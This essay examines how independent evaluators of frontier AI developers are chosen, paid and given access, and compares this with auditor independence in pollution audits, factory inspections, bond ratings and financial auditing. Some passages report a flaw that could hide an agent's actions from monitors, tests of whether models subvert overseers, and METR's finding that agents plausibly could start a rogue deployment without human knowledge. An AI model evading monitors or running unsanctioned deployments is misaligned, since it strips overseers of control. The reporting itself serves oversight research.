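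METR and Redwood also took part in a second exercise at OpenAI, which overlapped with the first and had worse terms for readers. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that, between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from each organisation tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They had deep access to code, documents and some technical staff, and found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary in October. The two organisations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the summary, although they could tell readers about redactions in the report on the first exercise. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified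 this.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that includes independent assessment, but agreeing on contracts was harder. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV in October, cites a Reuters report from earlier that week that both companies had sought significant control over what assessors could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. Another said that disputes over redactions arise because information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to how risky a model is.

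The companies' fear is reasonable, because an assessor who has worked inside one developer may later work for a rival, and outside organisations can be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) followed on 15 October. It requires assessors to have expertise and independence, and says they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the other two conditions are freedom to publish and sufficient access, including to information about how models were trained and how their safeguards work.

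Not every assessor gets all four. In the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, an assessor carries out a narrow investigation and needs the company's approval to publish. In the middle tier, the assessor receives more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions it can challenge publicly. The top tier, which only METR has reached, has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access.

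Six METR staff now have Anthropic computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model will act against its developers' intentions. The METR staff cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified if it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

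Anthropic compares this arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank does not choose its examiner.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it printed a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

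That table is a real improvement over saying nothing, but much of the report still fails Buck's test because its conclusions rest on facts that readers don't have. METR also writes that Anthropic could redact any non-public information for this assessment, which seems broader than the narrow, predefined categories in the October announcement. It isn't clear whether the October terms governed this work, but if they did, the categories are less narrow than they sound.

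METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated AI research, and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and their lack of detail, and thought the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic later gave METR more access than any other assessor, where a cynic would have expected it to give less, though one case cannot prove that a developer will always reward a critic.

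SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It has published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and is examining the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the next, from August. Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. A periodic risk report does not necessarily cover a new model. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a LessWrong forum post about Claude Mythos 5.1, criticises Anthropic for disclosing no outside assessment of the non-public chemical and biological evidence for that model. It argues that such a check was warranted because the company's own judgement relied largely on subjective evidence.

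### OpenAI's protocols

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and guard against blind spots. OpenAI added seven principles for assessors in September 2026. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these include time for the developer to fix problems before anyone publishes them. This delay makes sense for a security hole, which attackers could exploit, but less sense for a finding that managers broke their own rules, because a patch can't fix that.

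OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, sets out the terms for embedded assessors. OpenAI agrees a scope with each assessor and then provides the access it thinks the scope requires, rather than using tiers. Assessors work in a secure area on its premises. The protocols also cover how disputes are settled, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period can protect OpenAI as well as readers of the assessments, because it delays when someone who has seen the company's source code can join a competitor.

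The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms for each assessor. Apollo has the most elaborate task. Its six staff will test four claims over four months: that training did not reward models for subverting their overseers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it when used inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts) and will set its own priorities within that run. The scope of a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, has not yet been agreed.

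Transluce has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's tests of a model's behaviour are good enough and broad enough. The two organisations plan a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would also cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. The effect on release decisions may matter more to anyone relying on the assessments, because good tests don't protect people if managers ignore the results.

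Apollo's terms contain the most unusual rule, which covers what OpenAI employees tell its assessors. OpenAI approves in advance which staff Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

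Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring tool was switched off for a week in October. Apollo can look for records of the gap and, if it finds them, publish the finding, subject to redaction. If it has no access to those records, it must ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI confirms the engineer's account, the company itself is on record. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but cannot repeat what the engineer said.

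The rule has a fair purpose, since engineers misremember things and a casual remark is poor evidence for a signed report. A formal statement also gives the company more to lose by lying. But employees may prefer to say nothing if they know that OpenAI will learn what was disclosed and, with a short list of approved contacts, could often guess who disclosed it.

Apollo's redaction terms resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has less freedom because it cannot publish results about internal-only models.

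### The dispute over employee-like access

Altman had promised in September that assessors would have "employee-like access", and critics quickly compared that promise with the protocols. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow and only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that talking with staff helps outsiders discover things they hadn't asked about.

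Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve each member of the assessing team, and could withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the article's factual points are easy to check against the published terms. OpenAI concedes one of them in a footnote to its announcement, acknowledging that METR's assessment is less expansive than METR had proposed.

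OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no settled standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

Both accounts can be true. Access to training records and unreleased models is much more than most outsiders have ever had, and probably enough for the narrow questions in the pilot, but it is plainly less than an employee has. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and thinks the four assessors are well chosen, but points out that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is a larger omission. By Brundage and colleagues' definitions, the pilot consists mostly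 of evaluations and reviews, and little of it would count as an audit of the organisation.

OpenAI's recent firing of three safety researchers who were closely involved with the METR report on the Hugging Face attack made the dispute more bitter. Mowshowitz reports that the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the firings were justified, and the public record is not enough to determine this.

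All three researchers said that the pilot's structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants, and that the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he had watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access. Given what Altman had already promised, he asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", and nobody had a good answer.

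The dismissed employees are not neutral witnesses, but they know more about the company's dealings with assessors than almost anyone outside it. The dismissals may also affect the pilot, even if OpenAI had good grounds for each one. The remaining employees now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over information and an outside assessor, which could make them more guarded when they speak to Apollo.

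Anthropic lets its employees speak to METR without a list of approved contacts. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms are closer to that proposal than OpenAI's are.

### The money and the other business

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it does accept free model access and usage. The Hugging Face inquiry used roughly $400,000 of OpenAI credits, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire audit at their lowest assurance level. METR can afford to forgo fees because donors support it. In August 2026, it announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, and the credits equal less than 0.6% of that amount.

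METR therefore does not depend on fees from any developer, and it seems to depend little on credits. Its donors would have an interest in what it publishes if they held large stakes in a developer, so a relying party should ask who they are and what stakes they hold. METR could also find it hard to fully meet Anthropic's condition that an assessor should not depend on the company operationally, because it can study unreleased models only if their developers give it access. Some of its work doesn't require that access. For instance, it evaluated models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba without cooperation from either company.

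Accenture has commercial ties to Anthropic. It agreed to buy Faculty in January 2026 for about $1 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Accenture To Buy UK AI Group Faculty In Billion Dollar Deal*. By then Accenture and Anthropic had already announced a joint business group with a practice built around Claude, and Anthropic expected about 30,000 Accenture staff to receive training on its models.

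Faculty will nonetheless evaluate Anthropic's models, attack them to find weaknesses, and check whether they behave as intended. Accenture is in a similar position to the invented firm with the $4 million software contract, except that Accenture makes money by helping its own clients use the developer's product. An adverse report on Claude could unsettle customers whom Accenture has advised to buy it, which creates a self-interest threat. Accenture also promotes Claude to those customers, which creates an advocacy threat. Accenture could probably survive the loss of Anthropic's business, so it may satisfy a rule against financial dependence, but an informed outsider would still doubt its independence in appearance.

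Faculty has expertise and isn't tied to one developer. eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026) says it has worked on safety with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic could use that expertise without asking readers to rely on Faculty's signature, for example by having an assessor with fewer ties hire Faculty as a subcontractor. The current arrangement gives Faculty less access and fewer publication rights than METR has, so its signature matters little for now.

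Goodfire has a different arrangement with OpenAI, in which Goodfire's researchers will use their company's platform to monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve the models' alignment. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If Goodfire later gave a clean report on a model it had helped to debug, it would be reviewing its own work.

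He also cites a report by the technology publication The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down. Goodfire evidently wants to remain a separate company, but its owners know that OpenAI might be interested in buying it again. Goodfire may be very good at finding faults, and OpenAI is sensible to want its help, but being called an "assessor" is not enough to make it a fourth independent signatory.

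The published terms do not make clear who pays for Apollo's and Transluce's work at OpenAI, a basic fact that a reader of an ordinary company audit could find out.

### Google, Meta, xAI and the government institutes

Google, Meta and xAI have published no scheme comparable to Anthropic's tiers or OpenAI's protocols. Most of what outsiders know about their dealings with METR comes from METR. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report. For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to specific non-public information, such as how they used those models internally. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge.

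That shows that Google and Meta will give an outsider access for a joint exercise, perhaps more readily when their rivals do so too. It doesn't show what they would accept on their own, or who would control publication. There is even less evidence about xAI. METR lists it among the companies that have provided access and free usage, but lists no assessment published in partnership with it.

Governments also have their own assessors. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test frontier models under voluntary agreements. The American centre signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. A search found no published text specifying what either institute may inspect or whether a developer can withhold an unfavourable result.

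## Whether being paid by the auditee changes the findings

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own assessors, and the published terms often omit who pays them. Critics of auditee-pays arrangements expect assessors to report fewer faults when the auditee chooses and pays them than the same assessors would report otherwise.

A fair test of whether being paid by the auditee changes the findings would vary who chooses and pays the assessors while keeping the assessors and auditees the same. Comparing paid assessors with unpaid ones would not be enough, because a charity may look for different faults from a commercial firm, and companies with something to hide may avoid paying for an audit at all. The test also needs an independent measure of the auditee's actual faults, since a short list could mean a lenient assessor or a well-run company. An experiment on Indian factories came close to meeting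 all these conditions.

### Factory pollution in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and waste water, and sends the readings to the state regulator. The scheme's rules include strong safeguards. Audit teams must renew their certification every two years, an audit firm may serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can disqualify an auditor that files false reports.

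Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. This gap suggested that many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a randomised trial with the regulator's cooperation. They put 233 plants into a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the old one. Under the reform, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the testing and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the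 re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also re-checked plants in the old system without warning those plants' auditors. The table combines the study's estimates for all pollutants.

| | Plant chose and paid | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
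| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Excess of reported over real compliance | 29 points | 5 points |
| Chance that a reading reported as compliant was really over the limit | 34% | 8% |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The last row is calculated from the others, assuming that auditors erred only in the plants' favour. A clean reading lowered the chance of a violation from 44% to 34% under the old system, which gave the regulator rather little information, and from about 38% to 8% under the reformed one.

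Under the old system, auditors also reported that 73% of plants had particulate air pollution in a narrow band just below the limit. Re-checks found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit. The pattern is suspicious because an auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one that passes without standing out.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant in the reformed system, a difference that better auditors moving into that system can't explain. A stricter test, which compared the same firms' reports with the re-checks, found a difference in the same direction but was too imprecise to be conclusive (p = 0.12).

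About six months after the last audit visits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, and the small fall in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the overall reduction. Capping their readings at the 99th percentile shrinks it to 0.11, though the researchers give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

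The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many remained over the limit. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was up to one and a half times over the limit, but in more than 70% where a plant exceeded ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour mainly where they could lead to punishment.

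*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' report to a funder, also describes their test of a simpler remedy, which doubled government inspections at randomly chosen plants from about two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution.

### Which part of the reform worked

The trial's main weakness on the question of payment is that it made all the changes together, with a sample too small to test each one separately. The results show that the combined changes worked, but not how much of the effect came from plants no longer paying their auditors directly.

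Auditors in the reformed system reported higher pollution from the start, before the bonus was introduced, so the other changes must have had some effect. When the bonus began, their readings rose by another 0.26 standard deviations. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at their ordinary plants after a recent re-check elsewhere, perhaps because they realised that any plant could be re-checked. The evidence on the bonus and recent re-checks does not come from random assignment, so it is weaker than the main result. The 80% fall in false reports comes from the last season of the second year, when all four changes were in force, and there is no equivalent figure for the first year.

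Higher pay could have helped even without any conflict of interest. An auditor who receives 45,000 rupees for one plant and 24,000 for another might do proper tests only at the first. But low pay doesn't explain why the invented readings so consistently favoured the client.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depended on one another. If a central pool pays but plants still choose, plants can shop for a lenient auditor. If the regulator assigns auditors but lets the price fall below the cost of testing, the auditors will skip the tests. And if nobody re-checks the work, an auditor can pocket the higher fee, or take a bribe as well. This reasoning is persuasive, and it means the trial does not support a central payment pool by itself, though people could easily cite it that way.

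### When only the payer changes

Two other bodies of evidence come closer to isolating the effect of payment, though their designs are weaker. One concerns inspectors who check overseas factories on behalf of Western brands for violations such as child labour, blocked fire exits and underpayment. The brand pays for some of these inspections, and the factory or its agent pays for others.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses records of 16,795 inspections that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. It compares inspections of the same factory, which removes the effect of lasting differences between factories. Inspectors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, or about 5.9 instead of 6.5.

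The payer was not assigned at random, so factories may have differed in other ways depending on who paid. The researchers' interviews suggested that brands usually decided who would pay and did not base the decision on a factory's record, which makes this less of a concern but does not rule it out. Nobody re-checked the findings either, so it is unclear whether the missing 0.6 of a violation was real.

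In this evidence, payment by the auditee influenced the findings, but who carried out the inspection mattered about as much. Teams that included someone who had inspected the factory before reported 4% fewer violations. Compared with all-male teams, all-female teams reported about 6% more violations and mixed teams 7% more. Better-trained teams also reported more, and seven extra training courses for a team's most highly trained member were associated with roughly one extra violation.

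The effect looks much smaller than in Gujarat, although the two studies measure different things. One plausible reason is that the factories paid but had little say over who inspected them, so they usually could not switch to a more lenient auditor as a plant in Gujarat could. If that is right, letting auditees choose their assessor distorts the findings more than having them pay for the audit.

An average of 8% can also hide a rare but very serious omission, because a missed locked exit counts as only one violation in the data. Short and colleagues mention a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked exits. The case doesn't show that payment was to blame.

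The other evidence comes from bond ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for them. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974, so for four years issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and the gap disappeared once issuers paid both agencies. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where leniency would be most tempting. A general change in the bond market in 1974 would not easily produce that pattern.

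Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after issuers started paying, agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting default relative to agencies that investors still paid. It concludes that the higher ratings found by Jiang and colleagues are consistent with agencies being better informed. Perhaps a company that pays for a rating also gives the agency more information. An agency could both know more and favour its client, and without an equivalent of the Gujarat re-checks it is hard to say which effect was larger.

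Having someone other than the auditee pay does not make an assessor neutral. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found signs that agencies paid by investors favour the positions those investors hold, though less so when the rated company's own investors are sophisticated. An insurer that had already agreed to cover a developer would have a similar reason to want a favourable audit.

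### Bias without a fee

Assessors who refuse payment may not avoid the problem. In the first experiment in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms read five difficult accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half imagined that an outside investor had hired them. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

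The cases were hypothetical, and no fee depended on the answer. The auditors also had reasons to be alert to bias, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias". A second measure, the auditors' own view of what the figures should be, differed in the same direction but not significantly. This is modest evidence that even a very weak prompt can bias professionals.

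The other two experiments used members of the public and real money. In each, 112 people formed groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of an imaginary company and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers privately estimated what the company was worth. They had a reason to answer honestly, because they earned a bonus if they came close to $14 million, the value set by a panel of accounting and finance professors.

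In the second experiment, sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Some advisers earned a fixed fee, some earned a share of their client's gains, and others could hope for future business from their client. The method of payment made no significant difference to these private estimates. In the third experiment, every adviser received a fixed fee, and the gap remained, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. The size of the gap did not depend significantly on whether advisers had met their clients.

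The advisers knew they might be biased but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers in the second experiment thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the professors'. In the third, 57% of advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for the underlying process, in which professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

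These experiments are limited as evidence about assessors because the advisers took a client's side before trying to be impartial, while an auditor is supposed to be impartial throughout. The results apply most directly to an assessor that also helps or promotes the auditee. They still show that a fixed fee, or no fee, does not guarantee an unbiased judgement, and that an assessor's sincere belief in its own fairness is weak evidence that it is fair.

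### Why bigger fees may not make audits worse

A well-known result in accounting research seems to contradict much of this. Accounting firms have long sold their audit clients other services, such as tax advice and consulting, and critics feared that this income would make auditors lenient. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined whether auditors that earned more from these services were less willing to issue going-concern warnings to financially distressed American companies. It found no significant association between the warnings and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. The paper suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed what they could gain from leniency.

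This is good evidence against the simple theory that auditors become more lenient as their fees rise, but it does not test whether being paid by the auditee affects their findings. The audited company pays every auditor in such a study, so the study can compare large fees with small ones but not payment by the auditee with payment by anyone else. Suppose that working for the client makes every auditor 10 percentage points less likely to give a warning, whatever the fee. A study of fees would correctly find that their size has no effect, while an experiment that changed the payer would find the 10-point difference.

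In experiments by Moore and colleagues, the side an adviser was on affected their private judgement, but the method of payment apparently did not. In the bond-rating study, however, ratings rose only for bonds with more at stake, including those that promised higher fees, so payment may matter more in some markets than in others.

Enforcement differs as well. If an American company goes bankrupt soon after its auditor gave no warning, everyone can see the mistake, and investors may sue. In Gujarat, before the trial, hardly anyone checked the readings, and the regulator's review of the reports was mostly a formality, so a lenient auditor risked very little. The accounting result is therefore more reassuring about faults that soon come to light than about faults that may stay hidden for years.

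### What carries over to AI

AI assessment has more in common with the unreformed system in Gujarat than with American accounting. The developer chooses the assessor, outsiders seldom repeat the work, and it is hard to sue anyone over an undiscovered fault. The trial's results are harder to apply to AI, however, because two competent assessors can disagree about whether a model is safe, while a pollution reading has a right answer that a second engineer can check with the same equipment. Re-checks would work best for evaluations, where another organisation could run the same four hundred chemistry questions on the same version of the model, and less well for judgements about a company's safety culture.

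Refusing fees, as METR does for its risk assessments, removes one incentive. But the developer still chooses the assessor, and the comparison between Gujarat and the factory inspections suggests that this choice may matter more than the fees. An assessor that needs access to the next model is in much the same position as the advisers who hoped for future business. Those advisers were no more biased in private than the rest, but two thirds of the revisions they suggested to their clients moved the valuation further in the client's favour.

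Developers can also reward assessors with access, which is a less familiar incentive because the law usually guarantees access in other fields. Plants in Gujarat risked closure if they filed no audit, yet roughly three in ten filed none in a given year. Duflo and colleagues saw signs that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were the ones not filing. An AI developer under a voluntary arrangement can avoid an unwelcome assessor more easily than those plants could avoid an audit. Assigning assessors at random would achieve little if the developer could then refuse them access.

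The factory inspections are relevant to embedded assessors, who are likely to return to the same company repeatedly. A 4% drop in reported violations is a small loss if the returning assessor understands a complicated system much better than a newcomer would. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be preferable where auditors need a long time to learn how a client works. Familiarity would be a bigger concern if the same few people stayed for years and nobody else checked their work.

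Relying parties can already use price as a clue to what an audit covers. If a firm offered a frontier audit for $50,000, far below the lowest estimate by Brundage and colleagues, a reader should ask which tests the firm had left out. The regulator in Gujarat could have asked the same about audits that cost less than the laboratory work.

Better reports may also do little by themselves. The plants that cleaned up were those with the most to fear from the regulator. If an adverse report would not lead to a penalty, lost sale or delay, a developer has little reason to change its behaviour, however honest the assessor is.

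In AI, METR's record is suggestive but anecdotal. METR took no fee and published unflattering findings about both Anthropic and OpenAI, but there is no way to know what it would have written for a fee, or what a paid firm would have concluded from the same evidence.

Researchers could get direct evidence by giving many assessors identical records from a model with known faults, telling half of them that the developer was paying and half that an insurer was, and counting the faults each group reported. By the usual statistical conventions, they would need about 40 independent judgements in each group to detect a difference as large as the one in Gujarat. To detect one as small as that between the professional auditors, 29% against 21%, they would need about 460 in each group. There are far fewer frontier assessors than that, so a bias of the smaller size could persist for years without showing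 up in their published reports.

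## What financial auditing requires of an independent auditor

Accountants have had much longer than AI assessors to work out how an auditor can be paid by a client and still report unfavorably on that client. Lawmakers have made many of the accountants' answers binding, often after weaker rules had failed to prevent a scandal.

### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

In 2000 the Texan energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Outsiders learned of the split because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had just required companies to publish it. The requirement was part of the SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, which also changed the rules on auditors' investments in their clients and on employment relationships between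 auditors and clients.

Enron hid debts in partnerships that its own chief financial officer ran, and Andersen approved the accounts. Four of the five threats to independence were present. The consulting income gave Andersen a reason to keep Enron happy. Andersen had done some of Enron's internal audit work, so it was partly reviewing its own work. Its staff had permanent desks in Enron's building, and several of Enron's finance managers had come from Andersen. When a partner in Andersen's technical standards group objected to some of the accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the Enron account. Enron restated several years of profits in November 2001 and filed for bankruptcy a month later.

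The scandals of that period cost investors billions of dollars as share prices collapsed, according to Saylor Academy's *More on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*. In July 2002 the U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which created the PCAOB to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. Sections 201 to 206 of the act contain most of its independence rules. The SEC turned these rules into detailed limits in Rule 2-01, part of its *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*. The European Union's Regulation 537/2014 is stricter on several points. It applies to the auditors of "public-interest entities", which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers.

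| Rule | Main threat | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial interests | Self-interest | No direct investment of any size; no material indirect one | No material direct interest; diversified funds allowed |
| Other services | Self-review, advocacy | Eight banned types, plus any the PCAOB adds | Eleven banned types; the rest capped at 70% of audit fees |
| Contingent fees | Self-interest | Banned | Banned |
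| Fee dependence | Self-interest, intimidation | No percentage | 15% of income for three years, then at most two more |
| Partner rotation | Familiarity | Lead and reviewing partners: five years on, five off | Key partners: seven years on, three off |
| Firm rotation | Familiarity, self-interest | None | Ten years, extendable to 20 or 24, then four away |
| Cooling-off before joining the client | Familiarity | One year | Two years for key partners |
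| Appointment | Intimidation | Audit committee appoints, pays and oversees | Audit committee recommends at least two candidates |
| Outside inspection | All five | Yearly for firms with more than 100 listed clients, otherwise every three years | National authorities, with power to inspect on site |

The European limits on financial interests and cooling-off come from a companion directive. The other European limits come from the regulation, which has applied in its current form since January 2024. The SEC's *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020) amended Rule 2-01, effective June 2021, but left the main American limits in place.

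### Shares, other services and fees

Under the SEC's Rule 2-01, owning a single share in a client disqualifies an auditor. The ban covers the firm, the audit team, the managers above it, the other partners in the lead partner's office, and their spouses and dependants. A flat ban protects independence in appearance because nobody has to judge whether $500 of shares could sway a partner.

Independence rules work only if someone checks compliance. The SEC ordered an outside review of PricewaterhouseCoopers, one of the largest accounting firms, which found in 2000 that almost half of the firm's American partners had reported at least one breach of the rules. Many of the breaches were probably trivial, but advising others on compliance was part of these partners' work. In 2020 the SEC amended the rules to focus on the ties most likely to threaten objectivity. *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules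 Governing Auditor Independence* (2022), from TXCPA, the Texas society of accountants, objects that the amendments ignored extensive evidence of poor compliance with the existing rules.

The investment ban also covers only what auditors own, not who owns the audit firms, and private equity funds have been buying stakes in those firms. One PCAOB member wants the board to consider what those stakes mean for independence, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). AI assessors can have outside owners too, as Accenture's purchase of Faculty showed.

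The bans on other services are mainly meant to stop auditors from reviewing their own work. American auditors may not keep a client's books, design its financial information systems, value its assets, run its internal audit, act as its managers, or provide it with actuarial, investment or legal services. Under section 202, the client's audit committee must approve in advance almost any other service the client buys from the auditor. The European Union's longer list adds payroll and many tax services, though member states may relax some of the tax bans.

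The European regulation also caps fees for the services it permits. Once an auditor has sold them to a client for three years in a row, its annual fees for them may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over those years. Under this rule, the hypothetical firm that earned $400,000 from assessing a developer could sell that developer at most $280,000 of other services a year, compared with the $4 million it was selling.

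Contingent fees depend on the result of the work, so an auditor might earn more for a clean report. Both jurisdictions ban them. The ban is clear and easy to implement, but experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that it is not enough to ensure a fair judgement.

Limits on fee dependence are meant to reduce an auditor's fear of losing a client. In the European Union, an auditor that earns more than 15% of its fees from one client in each of three consecutive years must tell the client's audit committee, which then considers whether another auditor should review the work before publication. If the share stays above 15%, the committee may let the auditor continue for no more than two further years. The international ethics code also uses 15%, but requires the outside review after two years and normally requires the firm to leave after five. British rules set the limit at 10% for listed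 clients.

Enron's fees would not have breached any of these limits. Andersen's worldwide revenue was more than $8 billion, so the $52 million Enron paid was well under 1% of it. But Enron was a very important client of the Houston office and the partners who worked there. A relying party should therefore ask how much a client matters to the people who sign the audit, as well as to their organisation.

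### Does a change of auditor help?

A new auditor has no friendships with the client's staff and no earlier opinion to defend, but it also knows very little about the business. Rule-makers disagree about whether the independence matters more than the lack of knowledge, so laws on auditor rotation vary widely.

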